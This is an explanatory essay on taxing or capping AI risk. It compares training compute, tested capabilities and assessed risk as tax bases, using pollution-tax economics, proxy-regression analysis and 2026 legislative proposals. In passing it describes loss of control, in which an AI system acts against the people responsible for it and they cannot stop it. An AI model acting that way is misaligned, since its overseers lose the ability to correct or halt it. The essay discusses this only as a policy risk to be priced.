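# Choosing what to tax or cap in AI: compute, capabilities or estimated risk

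## What a corrective tax or cap needs in order to work

A corrective tax makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. A cap limits the amount of the activity. Governments have used both against pollution for decades, and some researchers and legislators now want to use them, or similar measures, against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both must be based on something officials can measure, and nobody can directly measure the danger from an AI model. The three available substitutes are the amount of computation used to train the model, the abilities it shows in tests, and the risk that expert assessors judge it to pose.

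The economic case for a corrective tax or cap starts from the externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an example in 1920. Economists therefore also call a corrective tax a Pigouvian tax.

### A factory on a river

Suppose a dye works empties five tonnes of waste a week into a river, and each tonne does $30 of damage to farms and households downstream. That $30 is the marginal damage, the extra harm from one more unit of the activity. The owner could filter the waste, but each tonne costs more to remove than the last: $5 for the first, $15 for the second, $25 for the third, $35 for the fourth and $45 for the fifth. With no tax, the owner filters nothing, because filtering costs money and the damage falls on other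 people.

Now the government charges a tax of $30 for every tonne that reaches the river. The owner filters out three tonnes, because each costs less than $30 to remove, and pays the tax on the other two. The filtering costs $45 and spares the people downstream $90 of damage. The $60 in tax goes from the owner to the treasury, so it is not a loss to society as a whole. On these figures, the other two tonnes should still flow into the river, because removing them would cost $80 and prevent only $60 of damage.

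Setting the rate too low or too high does harm. At $10 a tonne, the owner removes one tonne and leaves two more that were worth removing. At $50, the owner removes all five, including two that cost more to remove than they cause in damage. Each mistake wastes $20 a week compared with the right rate.

Let B(e) be the firm's gain from emitting e tonnes and D(e) the damage to everyone else. The best level for society is e*, where one more tonne adds as much to the firm's gain as to the damage, so that B′(e*) = D′(e*). An untaxed firm keeps emitting until B′(e) = 0. A firm that pays a tax of t per tonne stops where B′(e) = t, so a tax of t = D′(e*) leads it to emit e*. Cropper and Oates (1992) derive the same rule in their survey *Environmental Economics* for an economy with many firms and many victims, where the marginal damage is the total harm an extra tonne does to all consumers and producers.

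Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that the owner and the people downstream could settle the matter by bargaining, without a tax. Cropper and Oates answer that this has limited relevance to most pollution, because there are so many polluters or victims that negotiating costs too much. Their answer seems even stronger for an AI catastrophe, whose possible victims, according to Faivre and Cen, include future generations.

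A cap of two tonnes would have produced the same result as the $30 tax. To choose that cap, though, the government would have had to know the owner's filtering costs as well as the damage, whereas the tax required only the damage. (If the damage per tonne rises with the amount of waste, the government needs both for the tax as well.) In exchange, the cap gives the government certainty about the quantity, which a tax leaves to the owner. Under tradable permits, often called cap-and-trade, the government fixes the total and lets firms buy and sell shares of it, so the firms with the cheapest reductions make most of them.

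### Why the base comes first

A tax has a base, the quantity it falls on, and a rate, the charge per unit of that quantity. A cap has a base and a limit. In the example, the base was tonnes of waste, and the argument depended on someone being able to weigh the waste.

Suppose instead that nobody can monitor the outflow, and the government taxes the cloth that the factory sells. The owner can now lower the bill only by dyeing less cloth. A filter would still protect the river as well, but it would not lower the tax, so the owner does not install one. This is why Cropper and Oates insist that the tax fall on the polluting activity itself and not on some related output or input. They allow that where direct monitoring is not feasible, a tax on a closely related quantity may be the alternative, at some loss of efficiency. Such a quantity is called a proxy because it is measured in place of a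 harm that cannot be measured.

Replacing the tax with a cap would not help, because a cap on cloth gives the owner no more reason to filter than a tax on cloth does. So the choice between a tax and a cap matters little until a government has worked out what it can measure and how closely that measure tracks the harm.

Faivre and Cen add that officials must be able to verify the tax base from records, and that the firm must be able to reduce it, or the tax cannot change what the firm does. They also give an example of how a small difference in the base can greatly change what firms do. Suppose a government offers a tax credit to AI developers for compensating the writers and artists whose work they train on. Developers will sign a few large licensing deals if the credit depends on the sum paid, but will make many small payments if it depends on the number of people paid.

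### From training compute to harm

The AI harms at issue are rarer than river pollution and much larger. Severe misuse means that someone uses a model to do grave damage, for instance to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A large cyberattack here means one that a model carries out, or makes possible for attackers who would otherwise lack the skill, and that causes losses for companies, governments or infrastructure.

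Faivre and Cen treat all three as possible externalities, because the developer collects the gains from a powerful model while the losses fall mostly on others. They also argue that catastrophic risk harms society even if no catastrophe happens, because people live in fear and society spends money on precautions. These harms are real but awkward to tax, since they depend on what people believe about the danger as well as on the danger itself.

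For a catastrophe that has not occurred, a corrective tax should fall on expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over the outcomes. Expected harm is several steps removed from anything a developer can count. The developer uses some amount of computation to train a model, and the training gives the model certain capabilities. The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and restrictions on what the model itself can reach. The expected harm depends on all of this and on the people who get hold of the model.

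Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why training compute is related to risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computation to train it, and lower error tends to bring better capabilities. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes any failure more serious. Each of these links is only a tendency, and the uncertainty accumulates between compute and risk.

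The first step is easy to measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The count is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the time they run. Heim and Koessler work it out for an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one such chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 chips running for ten weeks at their full rated speed. (FLOP per second describes a chip, while FLOP describes the whole run. The two are easy to confuse.)

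A developer knows these numbers and can estimate them before training begins. The company that rents out the chips can confirm them without learning anything about the model's design. There is no comparable figure for capability or risk. Measuring capability requires a trained model and tests that bring out what it can do. To estimate risk, assessors also have to judge whether the safeguards will hold and who might try to get around them. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities and risk estimates are better proxies for risk than compute is, but much harder to measure.

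Training compute is easy to measure, but taxing it gives developers no reason to add safeguards. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP. One keeps the model on its own servers and screens its users. The other publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it and remove the safeguards. A tax on training compute charges both developers the same amount. A tax on estimated risk could charge the second developer more, but only by as much as the assessors could defend, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute their estimate.

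Timing favours taxing or capping compute, which can be measured earliest. Faivre and Cen suggest placing a tax close to a product's use when the harm grows with use, and close to its production when the harm is difficult to reverse, as with the unrestricted availability of powerful models without guardrails. Once copies of a model are circulating, the developer cannot recall them, and a tax based on tests or risk assessments may come too late to have any effect.

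How well compute works as a tax base also depends on which harm the tax is for. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal aimed at making AI more efficient, lists each company's FLOP usage as a possible base for a Pigouvian tax, alongside data-centre electricity and carbon emissions. On a given chip, more operations use more electricity almost by definition, but the link from operations to a bioweapon or an out-of-control system depends on every step described above.

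### Correcting harm, raising money and triggering duties

A government that wants to correct a harm sets the tax rate near the marginal damage, hoping the activity will shrink or become safer. If it wants revenue instead, it can tax whatever is easy to collect from, and may prefer that firms carry on as before. Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity, in force since July 2026 at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, looks like a revenue tax. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year, so past that point the industry as a whole pays nothing extra for using more power. A tax meant to discourage power use would be unlikely to include such a refund.

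A threshold is a level of some measured quantity above which legal duties begin. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that exceeds the threshold a hundredfold takes on the same list of duties as one that barely crosses it. The threshold neither taxes further compute nor forbids it, although the cost of the duties may lead some developers to stop just short.

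This difference limits what a tax designer can learn from existing research on compute. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. If the filter catches a harmless model, the regulator learns this from later tests and can lift the precautions. They advise against letting compute alone determine what measures a developer must finally take, because they regard it as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Under a compute tax, no later tests follow, and the amount of compute alone determines what the developer owes. Their argument for compute thresholds is good, but it does not extend to a compute tax or cap.

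### The law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a tax aimed at catastrophic AI risk or an enforceable cap on it. Legislators have instead imposed duties on developers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's guide to these rules for companies, that the federal government has relied largely on voluntary commitments and that bills to require audits and testing have not become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but current proposals would also impose duties rather than a tax or cap. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite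 a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits for cases where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Many AI taxes have been proposed, but they have other targets. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts its options by who would pay, from data-centre operators to employers who automate jobs. Their purposes include raising revenue and addressing layoffs, concentrated power and the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours. Two US senators have proposed taxes on the gross revenue of data centres, and Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) still lists these as proposals.

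Caps have come closer, in the form of bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, defined in part as AI that outperforms people in most fields. It also contains something very like a compute cap. According to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), developers would have to halt work on systems at or above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had a safety review in place. The European Act uses the same threshold to trigger paperwork and testing obligations rather than a halt.

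In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted to prohibit superintelligence within the city. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, told reporters that the city cannot currently enforce it because experts disagree about what would count as superintelligence and when it will arrive. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. A ban is a cap set at zero, and Bloomington's applies to something no one can measure. Rollo says he was less concerned with enforcement than with getting hundreds of other cities to pass the same law, so that state and national lawmakers have to take up the question.

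## How closely the thing taxed must follow the harm

A tax on any proxy, whether cloth or training compute, is too high or too low for some of the firms that pay it. Some of these errors do society very little harm, while others remove most of the benefit of targeting the tax. Economists can often tell which is true of a given proxy from surprisingly little information.

### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

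Doubling the error in a tax rate quadruples the loss. At the dye works, setting the tax $20 too low or too high wasted $20 a week, while an error of $10 wastes only $5. At a rate of $20, for instance, the owner leaves one tonne too many, which would have cost $25 to remove and does $30 of damage.

The loss from a mistaken tax grows with the square of the error, because a larger error changes more purchases and the worst of those changes waste more. If people buy s fewer units of a product for each extra dollar of tax, a tax that differs from the harm by e dollars per unit changes their purchases by s × e units. The waste on each of those units ranges from almost nothing to e dollars and averages e/2, so the total loss is ½ × s × e². For several products, the loss is ½ × s times the sum of the squared errors, if every product has the same s and buyers do not switch between products.

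### How R-squared grades a proxy

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) builds a method on this formula. Suppose a government wants to tax each product at h, the harm it does per unit, but can observe only one attribute f as a proxy, such as a car's official fuel consumption. Its tax must then be a straight line in that attribute, t = a + b × f, and the error for each product is t − h. The government should choose a and b to minimize the sum of the squared errors, which is how least-squares regression fits a line through scattered points. The best tax on the proxy is therefore the regression line of true harm on the proxy.

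A regression also produces R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. With h̄ as the average harm,

R² = 1 − Σ(t − h)² / Σ(h̄ − h)²

The top of the fraction is proportional to the loss under the proxy tax, and the bottom is proportional to the loss under a flat tax that charges every product the average harm. Both losses contain the factor ½ × s, which cancels. R-squared is therefore the share of the ideal tax's gain over the flat tax that the proxy tax achieves. Economists can calculate this share from the harm and the proxy for each product alone, but to calculate the loss in dollars they also need to know how buyers respond to prices.

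In an invented example, developers can train four kinds of AI model. The table gives the expected harm from training one model of each kind, the compute it uses before and after the government introduces a tax, and the tax the best line produces each time.

| Model | Harm | Compute before | Best tax before | Compute after | Best tax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.0 |
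| C | 3 | 4 | 4.7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 7.7 | 4 | 7.5 |

Before the tax, the best-fitting line is a charge of 1.70 plus 0.75 per unit of compute. Its squared errors total 12.9, against 29 for a flat tax of 4.5 on every model, so R-squared is about 0.55. More than half the loss comes from model B, which uses little compute but does a lot of harm, perhaps because its developer publishes the weights.

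The R-squared of 0.55 understates how much of an ideal tax's benefit the compute tax achieves, because it measures only how well the tax separates one model from another and leaves out the gain from making AI development more expensive on average. With no tax, the errors equal the harms, and their squares add up to 110. On the same formula, the flat tax removes 74% of that loss and the compute tax removes 88%. The gain from raising the average cost is easy to lose, however, because the government has to know the average harm to set the rate.

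The result holds only if the harm from one more unit of a product stays the same whatever the tax is, and demand changes roughly linearly with price. In addition, products taxed too much or too little for their harm must not be unusually sensitive to price, and the errors in the tax must not be similar for close substitutes.

This last condition is the least obvious. If the tax on each of two rival models is $3 too low, a customer choosing between them still sees the right price difference, so the error does not distort that choice. R-squared counts the error anyway and so understates how well the tax works. When close substitutes have similar values of the proxy, R-squared instead overstates how well the tax works, because buyers switch mostly among products that carry nearly the same tax and few purchases change.

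### Cars, electricity and refrigerators

The US Environmental Protection Agency has rated the fuel economy of cars since 1978 by running them on a kind of treadmill, and in 2008 it introduced a more realistic test. Federal fuel-economy rules kept the old ratings. For the few hundred vehicles that the agency tested both ways, the two ratings implied lifetime fuel costs that differed by $1,700 on average, and by as much as $4,250 for some. Yet Jacobsen and colleagues regressed the new ratings on the old ones and found an R-squared above 0.97. Rules that use the old ratings can therefore achieve more than 95% of the gain available from the better ones, provided the regulator corrects for the old test being too optimistic on average. The errors that remain are small compared with the differences in fuel economy between cars. Without the correction, the loss could be large.

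The same rules ignore how long cars last, and this costs far more. A car's lifetime emissions depend on how much fuel it burns per mile and how many miles it lasts. Jacobsen and colleagues estimated those miles for each type of car by matching odometer readings from California's smog inspections to records of cars leaving the road. The official fuel rating explained 29% of the variation in lifetime emissions in their main figure, and between 17% and 34% in other versions. Fuel-economy rules thus achieve only about a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also accounts for longevity. For cars of the 1990 model year, that is about $0.8 billion out of a possible $3.5 billion.

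They also tested whether more attributes would help. Separate lines for cars and trucks raised R-squared by 0.013 at most. Adding a vehicle's wheelbase and width brought it to between 0.31 and 0.43, because a vehicle's size is related to how long it lasts. In the invented case, a surcharge on published weights that applied only to model B would raise R-squared from 0.55 to 0.98. But with only four models, a surcharge made to fit one of them is bound to look good. An extra attribute improves a compute tax only if it tracks some of the harm that compute misses.

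Pricing by broad categories can lose most of the gain from accurate prices, as it does in electricity. The cost of generating power changes every hour, while most households pay one price all day. Using 2012 prices from a large market in the eastern United States, Jacobsen and colleagues found that a special rate for 2 to 6 p.m. would capture only 4% of the gain from hourly pricing. Even a tariff with a different price for every hour of every weekday in every month would capture only 43%. A compute tax with one rate above a threshold and another below it would be similarly crude, since models on the same side of the threshold can differ enormously in the harm they do.

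Refrigerators are an example of how errors in a tax matter less when close substitutes share them. A refrigerator's emissions depend on how dirty the local power supply is, so a single national tax rate is wrong almost everywhere. With the country split into three grids, the ordinary R-squared is only 0.47. But the tax still achieves about 96% of the gain from an ideal tax, because buyers choose among refrigerators in their own region, where the errors are similar. This result depends on nearly every household owning one refrigerator whatever the price. AI developers can decide not to train a model at all, so errors shared by similar models would still matter.

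Training compute misses the effect of safeguards and open release, so it looks more like a fuel-economy rating that ignores how long a car lasts than like a slightly inaccurate fuel test. This is only a guess, because checking it would require a regression of harm on compute, and nobody knows the true harm of a set of AI models.

Assessors' risk estimates could stand in for true harm. Random errors in the estimates would lower R-squared by a predictable amount, which an analyst could correct for. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the proxy. If assessors rate a model as dangerous partly because it used a lot of compute, compute and risk will appear closely related in the regression because the assessors assumed they were.

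### What firms do after the tax arrives

The theory treats the attribute as a fixed property of each product. Jacobsen and colleagues describe their model as short-run and assume no technological change or new products. But a tax on compute gives every developer a reason to use less of it.

Suppose developers learn to train models B, C and D with half the compute, while model A has none to spare, and the harm from each model stays the same. They may have improved their algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute, or found a way to move some of the work outside what the tax counts. Even if the government now recalculates the best line, R-squared is about 0.47. If it leaves the old rate in place, the average bill falls from 4.5 to 3.2, and the tax achieves only about 11% of the ideal tax's gain over a flat tax of 4.5. (That figure assumes that developers do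 not switch between kinds of model.)

If all four models had halved their compute, R-squared would have stayed at 0.55, because a line twice as steep would fit just as well. The fit worsens here because some developers can cut compute more easily than others. It could improve if the developers that the tax overcharges happened to make the deepest cuts. But firms will cut compute wherever doing so costs them little, whether or not the harm falls too. A fit measured before a tax will therefore usually overstate the fit after it.

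R-squared also leaves out the most useful response to a corrective tax, making the same product less harmful, as the dye works did with its filter. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, call this the substitution effect. A tax on emissions also has an output effect, because it raises the price and customers buy less. A tax on the industry's output, like the one on cloth, has only the output effect.

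Fullerton and colleagues model a whole economy and find that, with plausible parameter values, a small new tax on emissions brings more than twice the gain of a small new tax on output. The gap is wider when firms can more easily replace pollution with other inputs. If an emissions tax would have raised the product's price by 12%, the best output tax is also 12%, even though it is less precisely targeted.

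In AI, safeguards correspond to the dye works' filter. A government that taxes compute instead of risk gives up a great deal if safeguards are cheap and effective, but little if they mostly fail, so that the only way to reduce the danger is to train fewer or smaller models. People who disagree about compute taxes may be disagreeing about how good safeguards can become.

### Whether the harm adds up

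R-squared has its simple meaning only if each additional unit of a product does the same harm as the one before. That assumption is reasonable for cars and carbon dioxide, but it may not hold for AI models.

Sammet and Wale, in a proposal written for an AI governance hackathon, would tax the training of AI models at a rate that rises with the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the model's weights). Their example is a $1 billion bill for ChatGPT. A reader objected in a comment that training AI models differs from burning fuel. A thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, so a carbon tax can sensibly charge them all the same rate. But the first company to train a model more capable than any before it exposes the world to a new danger, and companies that later train similar or weaker models add less. The reader's point is that taxing another ChatGPT does little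 for safety once a far stronger model exists.

Suppose the first model at a new level of capability adds 10 units of expected harm, the second adds 2, and the third and fourth add 1 each. A flat tax set at the average would be 3.5 per model. A developer that expects to gain 6 from training the first model would still train it, although the harm is 10. A later developer that expects to gain 3 from training the second model would not train it, although the harm is only 2. A flat tax high enough to stop the first developer would also stop many later ones whose models were worth training.

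The reader suggests a levy tied to the leading model. As an illustration, it might apply only to models with at least 30% as many parameters as the leader, and rise as models exceed that threshold by more. The reader admits that the argument depends on an intuition that risk follows a model's size relative to the leader rather than its absolute size.

The intuition behind taxing developers for being ahead is strongest for loss of control, where the danger comes from systems beyond anything people have managed before. It is weaker for misuse. If three companies keep a dangerous model behind filters and a fourth publishes the weights of a similar one, the fourth may do the most harm, yet the levy would charge it no more than the others. The first developer's share of the blame is also uncertain. If a rival would have reached the same level three months later, the first developer only brings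 the danger forward by three months.

The risks from separate models, even identical ones, do not add up exactly when the harm is a catastrophe that can happen only once. If each of twenty models has an independent 5% chance of causing it, the overall chance is 64%, not the 100% that adding would give, and the twentieth model adds about two percentage points rather than five. If each model's chance is 0.1%, simple addition is almost exactly right.

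Another way to charge the leaders more is to make the rate climb steeply with size. Sammet and Wale considered this but preferred a fee proportional to size. Suppose a government estimates how many parameters a dangerous model needs and sets the fee at that size to $1 trillion, so that nobody can afford it. If a developer then finds a way to reach the same ability with half the parameters, a proportional fee would still be an unaffordable $500 billion, but a fee that rises exponentially might fall to $1 million. A steep rate aimed at one danger point is therefore very vulnerable to slippage, the weakening of the link between a proxy and the harm.

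### What accuracy costs

A government could reduce all these errors by measuring something closer to the harm, but this usually costs more. Smulders and Vollebergh (2001), in *Green Taxes and Administrative Costs*, write social welfare as U = Y − T − D, where Y is people's private welfare, T is the cost of running the tax and D is the damage from pollution. A more direct tax raises Y, because firms can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, but it often raises T too. Among taxes that reduce the damage to the same level, the best has the largest gap between Y and T. It may be neither the most direct tax nor the cheapest to run.

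The cost of running a tax depends on how many taxpayers there are, how hard the base is to measure, and how much firms differ from one another. It also tends to rise with the rate, because firms have more reason to evade a higher tax and officials have more to check. When the cost rises with the rate, the best rate is below the marginal damage. A new tax also has set-up costs, and it is worth introducing only if its benefits exceed them.

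Carbon emissions are well suited to a tax on an input, because the carbon content of a fuel almost determines the carbon dioxide it releases. Smulders and Vollebergh note that firms have few ways to cut those emissions other than using less fuel or switching fuels, and that governments already collect duties on fuel. In Britain in 1986–87, running excise duties, including those on fuel, cost government and taxpayers a combined 0.45% of the revenue, compared with 4.93% for income tax. Smulders and Vollebergh conclude that a tax on an input should fully replace a tax on emissions when the input tracks emissions closely, cleaning up is expensive, and the input tax costs sufficiently less to run.

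Training compute probably meets the condition about running costs, but it may well fail the other two. It tracks harm loosely, and some ways of cleaning up, such as keeping a model's weights private, may cost a developer little. In their analysis, however, a mixture of input and emissions taxes can do better than either alone when cleaning up is cheap enough to matter but direct measurement is costly.

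The number of taxpayers is less of a problem for AI than for income tax. The reader who commented on Sammet and Wale's proposal guessed that fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of winning the race to AI that matches people across most tasks, and that perhaps twenty could advance AI in general. If a thorough risk assessment cost $20 million a year for each of twenty firms, the total would be $400 million a year, which is modest if the harm is a catastrophe. The harder problem is that officials might not be able to defend the resulting estimate, however much was spent on it.

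According to Fullerton and colleagues, Sweden charges large heat and power producers for the nitrogen oxides they emit. A company without measuring equipment pays as if it emitted more than is typical, which gives it a reason to install a meter. A government could likewise set a high charge per unit of training compute and lower it for developers that open their safeguards to inspection. But the Swedish charge works because nitrogen oxides can be metered, and inspectors would need a comparably reliable way to tell whether a developer's safeguards hold.

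## Taxes on chips, electricity and tokens

Legislators and economists in 2026 have proposed taxes at nearly every stage of the AI business that officials can measure. Developers buy chips, the chips use electricity, and the computation produces tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. Customers then pay for the service. Chips, electricity, tokens and revenue are all much easier to measure than safeguards. But most of the proposals are not meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a tax designed for another purpose can charge the most dangerous model almost nothing.

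### Who wants to tax what, and why

Taxes on electricity are mostly a response to complaints about local costs. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. According to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, larger data centres would pay more, and the tax could help offset rising household bills. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls Virginia's existing tax on data-centre electricity a first in the United States. An earlier plan from the state's Senate would have taxed backup generators instead. Mountain Media News' *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption* put the charge at $35 to $45 per kilowatt of permitted generating capacity, with the highest rate for the dirtiest generators, and the expected revenue at $1.8 billion over two years. Data centres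 rarely run these generators, so running them less would have saved almost nothing in tax.

Token taxes are mainly about jobs. Representative Greg Casar's bill would spend the revenue on public employment in housing, infrastructure and care. According to his summary, the rate would rise with unemployment. He argued in The American Prospect that a token tax is practical because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. But one sceptic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that officials could identify a single token when software can divide and rearrange text in endless ways. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants a token tax on commercial uses to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

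Several senators want to tax revenue. Brian Schatz's draft would tax the revenue of AI companies and help state and local governments hire people who lose their jobs to AI, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from January, would tax the gross receipts of data centres to help affected workers and communities. He has not settled the rate, but the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even a "low single-digit rate" could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. Revenue taxes ignore costs, so a data centre that makes $10 of profit on every $100 of sales would lose 30% of that profit to a 3% tax. According to Mayer Brown, Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% rate, which would take the entire profit unless the data centre raised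 its prices.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI industry. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that his bill would impose a 50% tax, paid in stock, on any AI company with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. The bill describes its target as "systemically important" AI activity, but it uses a company's size as the test rather than the danger of its models, so a small company with an extremely dangerous model and no customers would owe nothing.

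Proposals to tax hardware are less specific. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The economist Brian Albrecht reports that Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, is promoting a "compute tax", and that the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson considers one a sensible way to slow automation. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) thinks most such proposals would tax the stock of chips and data centres rather than the services they produce.

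Catastrophic risk hardly appears among these purposes. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel count global security among lawmakers' worries, but complain that the debate turned to choosing a tax before anyone had settled its purpose. Sanders and Casar each have an AI tax bill, but their joint bill on superintelligence relies on a ban and a pause.

### A billion users against one unreleased model

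This example compares a routine chatbot with a model its developer has not released. The chatbot has a billion users and can do little harm beyond what a search engine already allows. Tests suggest the unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The chatbot handles a million tokens per user each year, keeps 100,000 chips busy and brings in $10 billion. The developer trained the unreleased model on 52,000 chips for ten weeks, and 200 employees now use it heavily. Each chip uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. All these figures and tax rates are invented, except Virginia's tax rate.

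| Charge | Chatbot | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at $1,000 per chip for a year's use | $100 million | $10 million |
| Electricity, at Virginia's 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $11 million | $1.1 million |
| Tokens, at 10 cents per million | $100 million | $20,000 |
| Revenue, at 2% | $200 million | $0 |
| Expected catastrophic harm | $1 million | $100 million |

The last row assumes a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, with a one-in-a-million chance that the chatbot causes it and a one-in-10,000 chance that the unreleased model does. A corrective tax would equal the expected harm, which is $1 million for the chatbot and $100 million for the unreleased model, but the taxes in the other four rows all charge the chatbot more than the unreleased model. Raising a tax's rate does not change which model owes more. To collect $100 million from the unreleased model, the electricity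 tax would have to be about $1 per kilowatt-hour, and the chatbot would then owe $1 billion.

Taxes on chips and electricity reach the unreleased model because they cover training as well as use. But they tax it too lightly compared with a popular chatbot, because running the chatbot for a year takes more computation than one training run. A tax on training compute alone would leave out the computation used to run models. A token tax might miss the unreleased model entirely. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens, or on requests from customers' software, largely misses training and development and may push firms towards computing that the tax does not cover. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would reach training too, but a large developer could avoid it by building its own data centres.

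Catastrophic risk depends partly on usage. A developer might use thousands of copies of an unreleased model to do its research, and the chance of losing control may well grow with the number of copies and the hours they run. A tax that reflected this risk would have to cover tokens that nobody buys. The developer probably counts them, but officials would have no customer bills to check the count against.

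### Harms that grow with use

Usage is the better tax base for harm to a data centre's neighbours, because each extra kilowatt-hour strains the local grid whether it is used to train a model with bioweapons expertise or to answer questions about cooking. An electricity tax is therefore close to the dye works' tax on waste, though a single national rate would be too crude because the harm varies by place. Faivre and Cen give the example of water, where a gallon drawn in a dry region does more harm than one drawn where water is plentiful.

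Misinformation also grows with use. Faivre and Cen describe false content as easy to produce and hard for other people to check, and they think nearly all generative AI systems carry the risk. If the harm is small and spread fairly evenly over a model's output, a token tax set at the average harm per token would be roughly right. Training compute would be a poor tax base here because it stays the same however many people use the model.

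Widespread misuse, such as fraud, probably grows with a model's number of users, so usage is a reasonable guide to the total but a bad one to which tokens do the damage. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would add $50 to the cost of generating a million scam emails of 500 tokens each, and a novelist would pay the same rate on drafts. As with a tax on training compute, the developer would not get a lower rate for blocking scammers.

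A scammer could also download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on a private computer where nobody counts tokens. Casar's bill taxes companies that use open-weight models to cut workforce costs. That is sensible for a tax about jobs, but it would not apply to the scammer.

### What Faivre and Cen would do about catastrophic risk

Faivre and Cen doubt that anyone can measure catastrophic risk well enough to price it. They call a model's capability, the probability of disaster and the expected harm "inherently speculative", and note that rare events are hard to quantify before they happen. They suggest that taxes on excess or windfall profits may be appropriate for the dangers of very large models. These taxes apply only to profits above some normal level, so they would fall on the companies that gain most from building such models.

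They acknowledge that a windfall tax would not price the harm of one more dangerous model or distinguish good uses from bad. It would also miss some of the most important developers. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia are making large profits. A windfall tax today might therefore tax the maker of the chips but not the developer that uses them to train a dangerous model.

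The better argument for a revenue or profits tax is that the money could pay for oversight, which can make the tax worth having even if it doesn't change developers' incentives. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, could receive up to $10 million under the 2026 budget. The $200 million from the invented chatbot's revenue tax would be 20 times as much. Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight, though, because it could otherwise go to unrelated spending, as Faivre and Cen warn.

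They also consider tying liability to training compute or the number of parameters, but expect firms to restructure to stay below any cut-off. They think reducing the tax for models that do well on safety tests could be more precise, but would need constant protection against gaming. Their most basic doubt about any tax on irreversible harm is that a company may simply pay it and carry on, and the money collected would not undo a catastrophe.

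### The economists' case against a compute tax

Albrecht's main argument is that compute is an input, something drug companies, weather services and banks use to make other things, so a tax on it distorts how they work. Say a weather service can produce a forecast with $100 of computing or $110 of staff time. A 20% tax on computing raises the first option to $120, so the service uses staff instead. Society spends $10 more than necessary, and the tax raises no money. A tax on the finished forecast would raise money without changing how the service makes it. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees developed the general result that governments should usually tax final goods and leave inputs alone.

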